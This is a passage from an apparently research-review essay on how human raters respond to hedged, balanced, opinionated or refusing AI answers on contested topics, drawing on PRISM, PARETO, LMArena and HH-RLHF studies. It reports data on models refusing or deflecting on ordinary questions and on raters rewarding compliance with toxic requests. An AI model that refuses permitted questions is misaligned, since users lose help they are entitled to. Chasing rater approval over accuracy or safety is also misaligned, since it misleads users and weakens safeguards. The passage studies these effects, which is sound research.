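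People's willingness to use a system that hedges is closer to what a rating measures. Kim, Liao and colleagues tested this in *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024) by changing only the opening words of answers. They gave 404 crowd workers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, half of them wrong. One group saw no hedges. For two others, half the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

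| Average result | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Confidence in its answers (1–5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Willingness to use it (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| Participants' own accuracy | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |

On all four measures, people who saw first-person hedges differed significantly from people who saw no hedges, but people who saw impersonal hedges did not differ significantly on any of them. First-person hedges made people more accurate but less willing to use the system. One participant called the system "very non-committal in its answers so I didn't feel I could trust it". A company that trains its system on user approval would therefore remove first-person hedges, even though they helped users most.

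Impersonal hedges had no such effect, and people were significantly more willing to use the system with them than with first-person hedges. People in the impersonal group still trusted hedged answers less than unhedged ones. Agreement fell from 84.7% to 70.9%, and confidence in the answer fell from 3.95 to 3.65. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly on the other three measures, so the evidence that impersonal wording is better comes mainly from the result on willingness to use the system.

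*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that people were less confident in a model's answer when its explanation contained the stronger hedge, "I am not sure", than when it contained "I am somewhat sure". Explanation length also changed their confidence, so an experiment on hedging has to keep length constant.

Raters may be more tolerant of vagueness when it isn't flagged. Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, gave 148 people AI-written biographical answers that contained doubtful details. Some versions highlighted the doubtful parts, others cut them, and others made them vague, so that "moving to Paris in 1950" became "moving to another country in the 1950s". Participants trusted the versions with cut or vague details more than the other versions, and didn't see them as lower in quality. This suggests that raters may not mark down empty answers,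 although the vague biographies still contained plenty of facts. They also contained fewer false statements, so participants may have had good reason to trust them more.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares uncertainty displays at different levels of detail and finds that not all of them make people more sceptical. Marking uncertainty token by token increased agreement with the AI, while a single indication for the whole answer reduced users' confidence in their own final answers.

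### Uncertain advice from a confident adviser

Research on human advisers helps explain why "I'm not sure" is rated poorly. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports eleven experiments in which 4,806 participants forecast uncertain events after receiving advice. They rated advisers who said they were "not sure" below confident ones, but did not rate advisers lower for giving a range of outcomes, a numerical probability, or a statement that one event was "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain.

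One exception is that participants disliked it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably", according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. A percentage or a range shows that the adviser has worked something out, while "probably" alone may sound like backing away from the advice. That explanation is a guess, but it fits later studies by Gaertig and Simmons (2023). In all but one of them, people leaned towards an adviser's forecast over their own more often when it came with a confidence interval, though not every difference was statistically significant.

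One possible reason is that the two kinds of uncertainty reflect differently on the speaker. *Dealing with Uncertain Situations* distinguishes subjective uncertainty, where the facts exist but a person doesn't know them, from objective uncertainty, where the facts are not yet settled. Subjective uncertainty may be more embarrassing because the ignorance is that person's alone. In a conference poster, Lohre (2020) proposes that decision-makers might admit uncertainty without losing credibility if they attribute it to the world instead of to their own ignorance.

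Audiences also differ in how they respond to confidence. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, report that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation is highly certain. Contested questions are seldom that certain, so more reflective raters might penalise measured wording less. However, all these experiments tested advice about forecasts, not AI answers to political questions.

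### Describing a disagreement is not hedging

The difference between an uncertain speaker and an uncertain subject is also what separates a hedged answer from a balanced one. "I'm not sure whether a higher minimum wage costs jobs" tells the user about the limits of the speaker's knowledge. "Economists are divided on whether a higher minimum wage costs jobs" is a claim about economists, and someone who knows the research well can make it without hesitation. These invented replies show how the two properties combine:

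| | Assertive | Hedged |
|---|---|---|
| One side | A higher minimum wage costs jobs. | I'm not certain, but a higher minimum wage may cost some jobs. |
| Both sides | Economists are divided. Some studies find job losses after a rise, and others find little or no effect. | I'm not sure, but there may be arguments on both sides. |

The assertive reply that covers both sides contains no doubt about the speaker's own knowledge. A conditional verdict can be just as assertive, and so can a verdict on uncertain evidence, such as "A small rise is more likely to help low-paid workers than to harm them." Gaertig and Simmons' participants did not give lower ratings to advice with similar wording.

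The experiments on hedging mostly compare the two columns of this table. Hosking and colleagues told the model to act as if it were unfamiliar with the topic, Zhou and colleagues searched for phrases that weaken a claim, and Kim and colleagues added an opening that cast doubt on the answer. Even the impersonal "It's not clear" in Kim and colleagues' study did not describe rival positions or who held them. Since none of these experiments compares a both-sides answer with a one-sided answer in the same tone, a penalty for hedging doesn't show that raters penalize or reward balance.

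In ordinary preference data, balance and hedging probably occur together, so a rater who rejects an answer could be reacting to either. Li and colleagues found that raters dislike answers that admit limits, but when such an answer also refuses to take a position, the raters could be reacting to the refusal. To separate the two effects, an experiment needs to vary either the positions in an answer or how assertively it states them, and keep the other constant.

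An answer can also describe a disagreement confidently and be wrong, as in "Scientists are divided on whether human activity is warming the climate." Crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study reported the fewest factual errors in the most confident-sounding texts, so raters may be especially likely to miss false balance when an answer states it confidently.

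## In existing preference data, do raters favour balance, opinion or refusal on contested topics?

Ordinary preference data contains many comparisons between answers that set out both sides and answers that argue a single side, which the experiments on hedging never tested. When someone asks several models about abortion, one may describe the debate, another may take a position and another may decline to discuss it. The person then picks the answer they prefer. These records show what raters chose among answers that models actually gave, but they can't isolate causes as an experiment can, because the answers differ in many ways at once.

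The most relevant records are in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, which was built around disputed subjects. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 paid participants from 75 countries and collected 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. They asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected the participant's values, and two about something controversial in their community, culture or country. Abortion, gender and the Israel–Palestine conflict came up often.

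At the start of each PRISM conversation, up to four models answered, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Kirk and colleagues didn't define a good answer. They told the models to keep to 50 words, so even a balanced answer is only a few sentences long.

### Finding preferences without a checklist

Li et al. and Sharma et al. began with a list of properties and tested whether raters liked them. That approach misses any property the researchers didn't think of. Movva et al. instead identified properties from the data in PRISM and six other datasets.

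Movva and colleagues first used an OpenAI model to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's gives a numerical description of how the two differ, but people can't interpret it. They therefore trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each difference from a few features. It had 32 features for each dataset and used about four of them for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive when answer A shows more of it and negative when answer B does.

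To name each feature, GPT-5 read five pairs of answers in which the feature was strong and wrote a short phrase describing how the two answers differed. It did this five times with different pairs. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, then tested each phrase on 300 other pairs by marking which answer it fitted better. Movva and colleagues kept the phrase whose marks best matched the feature's values, and dropped the feature if the match was not statistically significant.

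Finally, they estimated how well each feature predicts the raters' choices:

Pr(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count between the answers, and α accounts for any general tendency to choose answer A. The weight β measures how the feature relates to winning when length is held fixed. Movva and colleagues fitted this model separately for each feature and converted the results into changes in win-rate.

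For PRISM, the features together score 0.671 at predicting participants' choices, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on the same choices scores 0.722. The features therefore achieve about three quarters of the reward model's improvement over guessing, but both leave much of the participants' behaviour unexplained.

### What PRISM's participants rewarded

Of the 32 PRISM features, 23 have descriptions that passed the test, and 13 of those predict choices to a statistically significant degree. The ones that bear most on balance, opinion and refusal are these:

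| What the answer does | Change in win-rate (points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gives several informative sentences instead of refusing or briefly acknowledging the prompt | +44 | 23% |
| Gives substantive information on an abortion prompt | +11 | 4% |
| Discusses religion neutrally and on topic | +9 | 6% |
| Has a neutral, formal tone and avoids inflammatory or partisan language | +9 | 10% |
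| Avoids moral or political judgements and controversial topics | +8 | 12% |
| Has a neutral, impersonal tone and avoids first-person opinions | +5 | 10% |
| Doesn't present both sides' arguments | 0 | 12% |
| Avoids personal opinions and has a neutral, informational tone | −8 | 24% |
| States firm opinions instead of staying uncertain or neutral | −8 | 22% |
| Voices doubt and gives no answer | −10 | 12% |
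| Declines to give a personal view on a disputed subject | −14 | 20% |
| Has little real information about Israel and Palestine | −18 | 2% |
| Answers only "yes" | −32 | 3% |

Answering at all has by far the largest effect. Participants wanted information about abortion and Israel and Palestine, and they marked down answers that lacked it. The penalty for withholding a personal opinion is smaller but still substantial. In an otherwise even pair, a change of −14 points means the answer without an opinion wins about 43% of the time.

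Movva and colleagues describe this feature in their text as declining to express any stance, but its label is narrower. A model that withholds its own opinion may still explain the arguments. Kirk and colleagues' own analysis suggests that this difference matters. They searched PRISM for set phrases and found that refusals such as "Sorry I cannot engage" lowered scores more than disclaimers such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". Both lowered scores significantly, but the phrases, length and formatting together explained only 6% of the variation.

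Participants also disliked definitive opinions, though the effect was smaller (−8 points). This is consistent with the penalty for expressing uncertainty if the two features describe different kinds of answer. A tentative reply such as "Many people think the law goes too far, but it depends on how you weigh the two interests" still says something about abortion law, unlike "I'm not sure about that topic".

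### Neutral wording and two-sided content

Movva and colleagues conclude from these results that PRISM's participants prefer answers that present multiple viewpoints. They cite the nine-point gains for neutral discussions of religion and for neutral, non-partisan language. But an answer can have either feature while presenting only one viewpoint. For example, "Catholic teaching holds that life begins at conception" is neutral and non-partisan but gives only one position.

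When one answer in PRISM presented both sides' arguments and the other didn't, each won about equally often after adjustment for length. This is PRISM's closest test of whether raters reward balance, and it doesn't support the claim that they do.

The adjustment for length may hide part of a preference for balance. Two-sided answers tend to be long, and Kirk and colleagues found that longer answers scored higher. If participants liked two-sided answers because they contained more, holding length fixed would remove that advantage. An average of zero could also combine opposite effects. For example, two-sided answers might score higher than refusals but lower than well-argued opinions. The published figures don't separate these cases.

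The nine-point gain for neutral tone is also ambiguous, because the description combines "neutral" with "formal". In a separate comparison of twelve features across datasets, the largest effect in PRISM was that participants disliked an informal, expressive tone with jokes, exclamations and emojis. They may have been rewarding a serious manner on serious subjects more than political neutrality.

Two other features have almost the same description but opposite results. A neutral, impersonal tone without first-person opinions gains five points, while avoiding personal opinions in a neutral, informational tone loses eight. They can't both measure a general taste for neutrality. Perhaps one mostly separates calm answers from rants, and the other separates dry replies from conversational ones. Finding out would require reading the pairs behind each feature, which Movva and colleagues recommend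 before relying on any description.

### The same question in other datasets

The pattern changes outside PRISM. Results from four other datasets show how much:

| Dataset | What raters compared | What the answer does | Change in win-rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Replies from an AI assistant | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| LMArena | Answers from two models, on any subject | Refuses the request | −31 |
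| LMArena | Answers from two models, on any subject | Has cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| Community Alignment | Four answers from one model | Makes the answer depend on personal preferences and circumstances | +1 (not significant) |
| Reddit | Comments written by people | Gives a definitive answer | +8 |

The penalty for uncertainty in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collection, is not clear evidence against hedging, because the feature mixes doubt with deflection. When Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different embedding model, they found a matching feature for replies that dodge the question by expressing confusion or lack of knowledge. Such replies are closer to non-answers than to careful statements about weak evidence.

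The strongest examples of the refusal feature in LMArena, which earlier sections call Arena, come from requests for toxic content that one model refused and the other fulfilled. Voters overwhelmingly chose the model that complied, and a reward model can learn this dislike of refusals from relatively few votes. When Movva and colleagues reversed the winner in 1,000 of these pairs, a reward model trained on the altered data scored 46.2% on a safety test instead of 8.9%, where guessing would score 25%. But the 31-point penalty doesn't measure how people react to a refusal on a political question, because a voter who asks about gun control isn't in the same position as one who wants erotic fiction.

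The other LMArena result is limited evidence about balance. Movva and colleagues list disclaimers, hypotheticals and third-person attribution as examples of noncommittal framing. Most balanced answers use third-person attribution, as in "supporters argue" and "critics reply", so they would lose votes if voters disliked that wording on disputed questions. However, the feature covers every kind of subjective prompt on the site and combines attribution with disclaimers, which people may dislike for other reasons. LMArena voters showed a much smaller difference, of −3 points, when a model stated that it was an AI without personal experiences or opinions.

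*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Community Alignment dataset, whose raters neither rewarded nor penalised answers for depending on circumstances. One rater, for example, chose an answer about how well someone must know a language to get a job. On a scale from A1 for beginners to C2, it recommended B1 or B2 for most positions and C1 for some senior or research roles. The rater complained that a competing answer was too strict. Saying "it depends" was useful here because the answer stated the conditions and the level recommended for each.

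The Reddit result is based on upvotes for comments written by humans. Movva and colleagues used only pairs in which the winning comment had at least ten upvotes and twice as many as the other. These upvotes reflect what a Reddit community likes in its members' advice, which may differ from what people want from a chatbot. The analysis also found that Reddit users favoured informal language and witty one-liners, while HH-RLHF's raters disliked flippant jokes.

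Each dataset's features come from its own autoencoder, so similar descriptions in two datasets may refer to slightly different things. For a more direct comparison, Movva and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to check 10,000 pairs from each of the five datasets for the same twelve features. One of the twelve describes something like a good answer to a contested question, one that "discusses topics with cautious, context-dependent explanations instead of refusing or making categorical judgments". They chart its effects but don't give the values or discuss them in the text.

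A positive effect for this feature would be hard to interpret in any case, because the feature contrasts careful explanation with both refusal and dogmatism. Only a preference for careful answers over dogmatic ones would suggest that raters prefer caution to a firm opinion. A better test would have separate features for "explains cautiously instead of refusing" and "explains cautiously instead of taking a firm side".

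### Why the datasets conflict

A win rate depends on a dataset's prompts and candidate answers as well as its raters' tastes, and these datasets differ in all three. Prompts alone can change which answers look best. In PRISM, the same participants held both controversial and unguided conversations, and the models ranked differently in each. Zephyr-7b, a small open model, did better in controversial conversations than in unguided ones, where people asked about things like recipes and travel. Claude 2 did better in the unguided ones. Kirk and colleagues also found that GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena. They suggest this is partly because Arena had more coding and other practical tasks, and partly because the participants and their incentives differed.

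Comparing PRISM with Community Alignment shows the effect of the candidate answers most clearly. Both projects asked people to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models of very different quality, and they differed in tone, style and whether they engaged with the prompt at all. Community Alignment used one model, instructed to write four answers reflecting diverse values. These answers differed mainly in content, such as whether they stressed tradition, self-reliance or the environment, so we can learn little about refusals from raters' choices between them.

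Zhang and colleagues designed Community Alignment this way because, in their experiments, existing methods of collecting preferences could not capture some of the preferences people hold. This problem also affects balance, because a dataset can only show whether people prefer a two-sided answer to a well-argued opinion if it contains good examples of both on the same question. Models in late 2023 often didn't provide them. In one row of *prism alignment*, a public copy of the PRISM data, a participant asks whether Hamas or the Israelis are right in their war, and one model answers only "Hamas". If many of the definitive opinions in PRISM were this crude, an eight-point penalty for them is weak evidence of how raters would treat a reasoned verdict.

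Raters also differ. PRISM's participants were paid by the hour and rated answers to questions they had written themselves, while Reddit users upvote whatever they enjoy. Even within PRISM, Kirk and colleagues found that rankings shifted with the participants' region and with which 100 people they sampled. They also found that preferences differed among participants who had asked nearly the same question, such as "Does God exist?" Some PRISM participants wanted a model that would argue with them and others wanted neutrality, so an average can obscure what either group prefers.

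Movva and colleagues could examine differences between raters only in Community Alignment, where many raters made enough choices to be compared individually. The most divisive feature was the use of prose instead of lists, which most raters disliked but an estimated 18% preferred. None of the five most divisive features concerned whether an answer took a side. This is weak evidence about raters in PRISM, where answers varied much more in how they handled opinion than they did in Community Alignment.

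### How much the estimates can support

Correlations in preference data can easily mislead. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 points, one of the largest effects in the dataset. General hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Judging by the example pairs, raters probably rejected these answers because they didn't give them what they had asked for. In one pair, someone asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and one answer described outfits while the other urged them to rent or buy second-hand to protect the environment.

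The penalty for definitive opinions in PRISM could also reflect other traits of those answers, since Movva and colleagues adjust for length but not for which model wrote each answer. They also estimate each feature separately, so if neutral answers tend to be more informative, the estimate for neutrality will include some of raters' preference for informative answers.

Another difficulty is how Movva and colleagues turned PRISM's ratings into pairs. From each group of up to four rated answers, they compared only the top-rated answer with the bottom-rated one and treated the rest as ties. Suppose a participant rates a reasoned opinion highest, followed by a two-sided answer, a one-line opinion and a refusal. The analysis then uses only the participant's preference for the reasoned opinion over the refusal and ignores where the two-sided answer ranked. This method is well suited to detecting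 a dislike of refusals, but less suited to detecting a mild preference between two acceptable answers, which is usually the choice between balance and opinion.

The machine-written descriptions add more uncertainty. Across the seven datasets, the average correlation between the features and GPT-5-mini's marks was 0.33. A perfect correlation isn't realistic, because the marks take only three values while the features vary continuously. But with 300 test pairs, a correlation of about 0.18 is statistically significant after correcting for testing 32 features, so a description can pass even if it fits many of its pairs poorly. Movva and colleagues found similar features in HH-RLHF when they changed the embedding model or the random starting point. The features are therefore less likely to be accidents of one run, though the descriptions could still be imprecise.

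Three outside researchers reviewed 47 important features, none of them from PRISM, and judged all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful. Movva and colleagues also compared their method with the one in Findeis and colleagues' *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), in which a language model reads pairs of answers and proposes general principles behind the choices. Among the top ten features or principles in each of five datasets, 43 of the 50 from Movva and colleagues' method significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from the older method. The older method tended to find broad principles, such as answering directly, and missed Arena voters' preference for unsafe answers. This comparison also left out PRISM, so it doesn't independently check how participants there responded to neutrality.

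The features also leave out the prompt. Movva and colleagues embedded only the answers, because adding the prompt barely improved predictions on average. This makes the results harder to interpret for contested questions, since only about 30% of PRISM's conversations were of the controversial type, and a firm opinion about the best pizza topping may trigger the same feature as a firm opinion about immigration. The abortion, religion and Israel–Palestine features avoid this problem because their descriptions include the subject, but each covers only 2% to 6% of the pairs.

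None of these results shows that raters choose balance over correctness. Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions, because correctness might dominate raters' choices on them and embeddings probably don't capture it. The remaining answers can still contain factual errors, which the analysis can't detect. A neutral answer might have won because it was more accurate, or despite a mistake about abortion law that the participant didn't notice.

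PRISM participants strongly preferred answers with substance to refusals and empty replies and, less strongly, disliked flatly stated opinions. It is still unclear whether they would have preferred a good two-sided answer to an equally good answer with a verdict. Settling that requires answers written for the purpose, such as those that Stray and colleagues commissioned.

### An analysis in which refusal hardly matters

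The strong dislike of refusals in PRISM and LMArena seems to conflict with *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026), which reports that refusal does not strongly distinguish the answers people prefer from those they reject. Refusals appeared in 72–73% of both the chosen and the rejected answers. Giving a reward model a label for whether each answer was a refusal raised its prediction score from 0.74 to 0.76, on the same scale from guessing to perfect prediction. Adding a measure of toxicity raised it to 0.80.

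Oprea and Bâra's data came only from HH-RLHF, which was not designed around political or moral disputes. The refusal rate is also surprisingly high for a collection with many ordinary requests for help. They don't explain how they detected refusals, and a simple search for apologetic wording could miscount them. In one of their sample conversations, a user complains that some of the suggested pranks don't involve a pen, and the assistant replies, "No, sorry! All of these involve a pen". A search for "sorry" would count this as a refusal.

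The refusal rates may also match because the two records in each pair share text. In HH-RLHF, the chosen and rejected records contain the same conversation up to the last reply. Oprea and Bâra report average lengths of 956 and 940 characters, which look more like whole conversations than single replies. If they also searched whole conversations for refusals, any refusal before the last reply would count for both records, and the two rates would be similar whatever raters thought of the final replies.

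The small gain in prediction is weak evidence that raters don't care about refusals. The reward model already had the text of the answers, so it could learn whether raters tend to prefer or reject responses like "I can't help with that" without a separate label. The label could therefore add little to prediction even if refusals had a large effect on raters.

Even if the refusal counts are accurate, raters could have strong preferences about refusal that cancel out. In the same dataset, Movva and colleagues found that answers lost 14 points for going along with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing, and the same amount for expressing uncertainty or deflecting instead of answering directly. If a rater chooses an answer that refuses to help with a burglary and rejects one that refuses to help with a recipe, the chosen and rejected answers have equal refusal rates even though refusal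 decided both choices.

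## What happens to approval when answers are deliberately made balanced?

In ordinary preference data, balanced and opinionated answers usually also differ in length, quality and author. Stray and colleagues removed most of these differences by having a single model argue each side of a political issue, then merge the two arguments into a balanced answer under the same word limit. Their dataset, PARETO, contains 208,152 ratings from 7,434 people in the United States, who each rated four answers on seven statements.

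### One question, eight answers

PARETO covers 20 policy disputes that are mainly about values, including abortion, gun control, carbon taxes and a $15 federal minimum wage. For each issue, the researchers adapted a common survey question that splits people into two sides. They also collected ten questions per issue, nearly all from Reddit, because chatbot users don't phrase questions the way pollsters do. The questions range from strongly in favour of the policy to strongly against it, with two neutral ones per issue. For example, "Should Abortion be legal?" is neutral, while "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" is hostile to the policy.

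Each of the 200 questions has eight answers, for a total of 1,600. Five are default answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick, which were given little instruction beyond a target of 150 words. GPT-5.4 wrote the other three. In two of them it argued for or against the policy, and it was told to state the arguments as facts, without disclaimers and without attributing them to "supporters".

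GPT-5.4 wrote each balanced answer from its own two one-sided answers, in four short paragraphs. The first addresses the user's question and acknowledges several perspectives, the next two give each side equal space, and the last sums up the trade-offs. The instructions included "Do not take a side" and a 150-word limit. The argument for the policy comes first in half of the balanced answers on each issue. The researchers removed bold text and headings so that formatting couldn't influence anyone.

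In this design, neither greater length nor a weaker model behind the one-sided answers can explain a preference for two-sided ones, as they could in the PRISM results. The instructions also didn't call for doubt or tentative wording, so the comparison tests balance, not hedging. But the one-sided answers are pure advocacy, and no answer was designed to set out both sides and then reach a reasoned verdict. The experiment can therefore show whether people prefer balance to advocacy, but not whether they would prefer it to a fair-minded judgement.

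Each participant saw four randomly chosen issues. For each issue, they first chose one of the two positions, then read one question and rated one answer to it, without comparing it to another answer. They didn't know which model had written the answer or under what instructions. On average, about 19 people rated each answer and about 3,700 rated each of the eight types, so the averages over all issues are fairly precise. On a single issue, each type has only about 190 raters, divided between the two sides.

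### Maximum equal approval

Stray and colleagues use the ratings to test a definition of political neutrality, which they call maximum equal approval. Let s₁ be an answer's approval score from one side of an issue and s₂ its score from the other. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer scores higher with one side without scoring lower with the other. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

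y* = the answer y on the frontier that minimises |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|

The frontier is needed because equal approval alone is easy to achieve. An answer that both sides detest equally has no approval gap, and a refusal might come close to that. If the wording could vary in endless small ways, some answer on the frontier should please both sides equally, but the researchers could only look for the best of the eight types they had tested on each issue.

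The averages over all 20 issues show how the definition works. "Conservative side" means the people who took the more conservative position on the issue, whatever they call themselves. The last column is the plain average of the two scores, which is what a pool of raters split evenly between the sides would give. It is calculated from the published averages, and Stray and colleagues do not report it.

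| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Evenly split pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.685 |
| GPT-5.4, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.655 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.645 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.605 |

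Grok's default answers and the balanced answers both have a gap of 0.01 between liberal and conservative approval, but both sides rate the balanced answers higher, so Grok's fall short of the frontier. Grok's gap is small partly because its answers pleased liberals more on some issues and conservatives more on others, and these differences offset each other in the average.

The balanced answer is on the frontier on 17 of the 20 issues and comes closest to maximum equal approval on 12. No other type of answer comes closest on more than three. The instructions required equal space for the two sides, which did not guarantee equal approval. Conservatives might have trusted AI less in general, or either side might have thought GPT-5.4 had chosen weak arguments for its position.

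Approval was still mild. The score of 0.68 was slightly below 0.75, the value for "agree". Even people who read an argument for their own side only just reached "agree" on average.

The balanced answers also beat the best defaults by very little. In an evenly split pool, they lead Claude's default answers by 0.015 and one-sided advocacy by about 0.075. An ordinary answer from a good model therefore achieves most of the improvement over advocacy without the four-paragraph format. For GPT-5.4, which wrote both answers, moving from the default to the balanced answer mainly won over conservatives, who liked the default less. Their approval rose by 0.08, while liberals' approval fell by 0.03.

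The word limit may have made the default answers more partisan than the ones people usually see. In *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a forum user who repeated a *Washington Post* test reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 38.0% of its answers with a word limit and 16.7% without one. On disputes where each position had at least 30% support in the matching party, GPT-5.5 included arguments from both left and right 81.1% of the time. These are one person's figures, but they suggest that many default answers are already two-sided, and that a model is more likely to leave one side out when it has room for only a few sentences.

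### When would a one-sided answer win?

Conservatives still gave the conservative answer their highest approval on 17 of the 20 issues, and liberals gave the liberal answer theirs on 14. The balanced answer came first with each side on only one issue. It had the highest approval overall because readers who preferred their own side's answer rated the balanced one only a little lower, but rated the opposing side's answer much lower.

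The table makes it possible to estimate how lopsided a pool of raters must be before advocacy beats balance. Let p be the share of raters on the conservative side. The conservative answer has the higher average when

0.74p + 0.48(1 − p) > 0.68p + 0.69(1 − p)

Collecting terms gives 0.06p > 0.21(1 − p), so p must be greater than 0.21 / 0.27, or about 78%. The liberal answer has the same threshold, since it also gains 0.06 with its own side and loses 0.21 with the other. This threshold is again calculated from averages, and nobody tested a pool of that kind. Because the published scores have only two decimal places, the true threshold could be anywhere from about 74% to 81%.

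The majority a one-sided answer needs to win would also vary by issue. If raters on one side scored the balanced answer 0.15 lower than the answer arguing for their side, instead of 0.06 lower, and the other side's scores stayed the same, a 58% majority on the first side would be enough for its answer to win.

A head-to-head vote might come out differently from these averages. If every rater always picked the answer they approved of more, an evenly split pool would tie, as in the minimum-wage example with invented scores. But people choose less consistently when two answers seem almost equally good. Given a choice between the conservative and the balanced answer, conservatives would probably split, with a modest majority for their own side, because a difference of 0.06 is only about a quarter of one step on the rating scale. Liberals would choose the balanced answer more reliably, because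 0.21 is nearly a full step. If so, the balanced answer should win the vote too, though by less than the averages suggest. PARETO can't confirm this, because its participants never saw two answers to the same question.

### Readers who object to hearing the other side

On average, people's approval of the balanced answer was less than 10% lower than their approval of an answer that argued their own side. The gap was much larger on two issues. Conservatives on abortion approved of the balanced answer 26% less than of the answer that argued their position, and liberals on cutting police funding approved of it 14% less. Stray and colleagues attribute these gaps to disapproval of including the other side at all, since the balanced answers gave each side a paragraph of equal length.

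Some participants felt that way. One wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". But equal length doesn't guarantee equally good arguments. GPT-5.4 had to fit each case into one short paragraph, and it may have cut the points that opponents of abortion care about most. The drop on police funding is also less certain than the one on abortion. It comes from roughly 90 people per group and is one of the largest of 40 such comparisons, so part of it may be chance.

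Every participant also had to explain what they liked or disliked about the answer. The researchers took the comments of people whose average over the seven statements was at least 0.75, or at most 0.25, and had a model label the reasons they gave. People strongly liked 42% of the balanced answers they rated and strongly disliked 4%. For the one-sided answers, the figures were 34% and 14%. These are some of the reasons, as a share of the comments in each group:

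| Reason given | Default | One-sided | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked: presents both sides fairly | 29% | 14% | 66% |
| Liked: impartial even when it disagrees with the reader | 19% | 16% | 40% |
| Liked: agrees with the reader | 24% | 36% | 10% |
| Liked: takes a reasoned stance | 20% | 26% | 9% |
| Disliked: one-sided or unbalanced | 49% | 60% | 45% |
| Disliked: unclear or incoherent | 10% | 6% | 20% |
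| Disliked: fails to answer or misreads the question | 15% | 10% | 18% |
| Disliked: false balance | 6% | 7% | 10% |

The first two rows are direct evidence that many people noticed the balance and approved of the balance itself, rather than some other quality such as harmlessness. But among people who liked a one-sided answer, about a quarter praised it for taking a reasoned position, and a participant who read Grok's default response on gun control was glad that it stated its answer "without trying to sugar-coat it".

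Complaints of false balance, the both-sidesism that Fisher and colleagues describe, appear in 10% of the comments from people who strongly disliked a balanced answer. Few people did, so this is only about 0.4% of everyone who read one. The rate for default answers is about the same. The model that labelled the comments also found this complaint in 7% of the negative comments on answers that argue one side, where it makes little sense, so the labels are probably noisy. It labelled 45% of the negative comments on balanced answers as complaints of one-sidedness. Either these labels are wrong too, or many of these readers saw a partisan slant in an answer that gave both sides the same space.

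### What the approval scores leave out

Participants said whether they approved of the answer and whether it was fair, was biased against their view, included their view and summarised the issue well. They also said whether they could trust the AI and would use it again. None of these seven statements was about whether the answer had dealt with the question, and a balanced answer fits the one about summarising better than a verdict does.

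The comments fill this gap only slightly. Fewer than 1% of the people who read a balanced answer both strongly disliked it and complained that it failed to answer or misread the question. That figure excludes people who noticed the missing verdict but gave a middling score or were content. The survey also asked participants to imagine that an AI had given the response, so they were judging answers to a stranger's question. An onlooker may care more about fairness, and less about getting an answer, than the person who asked.

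Ratings of the seven statements rose and fell together. Stray and colleagues take this as a sign that all seven measure one underlying attitude, much as readers' judgements of a news story's accuracy, fairness and completeness tend to move together. This correlation supports their claim that approval reflects trust, because people who approved of an answer also tended to trust the AI and want to use it again. But it also means the ratings can't separate fairness from general liking. People rated an answer that argued their own side as slightly fairer than the balanced one, though the difference was 2% or less on average.

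Recruitment may also have affected the size of the effect. Participants had to pick a side even if they barely leaned towards it, and people with weak opinions presumably mind a balanced answer less than committed partisans do. But picking a side just before reading the answer may have made some of them feel more partisan. All were in the United States, and they were younger and more often female than the general population, although age and sex made little difference to the ratings.

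The study deliberately excludes factual disputes, which limits what its approval ratings can show about truth. Stray and colleagues still expect that maximum equal approval would push models towards accuracy, because each side will object to misleading arguments from the other, but they treat this as a hypothesis for future work. Partisans do have a motive to look for their opponents' mistakes, which the crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' study lacked, and Stray and colleagues cite research in which political motives helped crowds check facts. But partisans must also be able to recognise an error, and neither side would have a reason to check a false claim that flatters both.

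### Telling a model to be neutral

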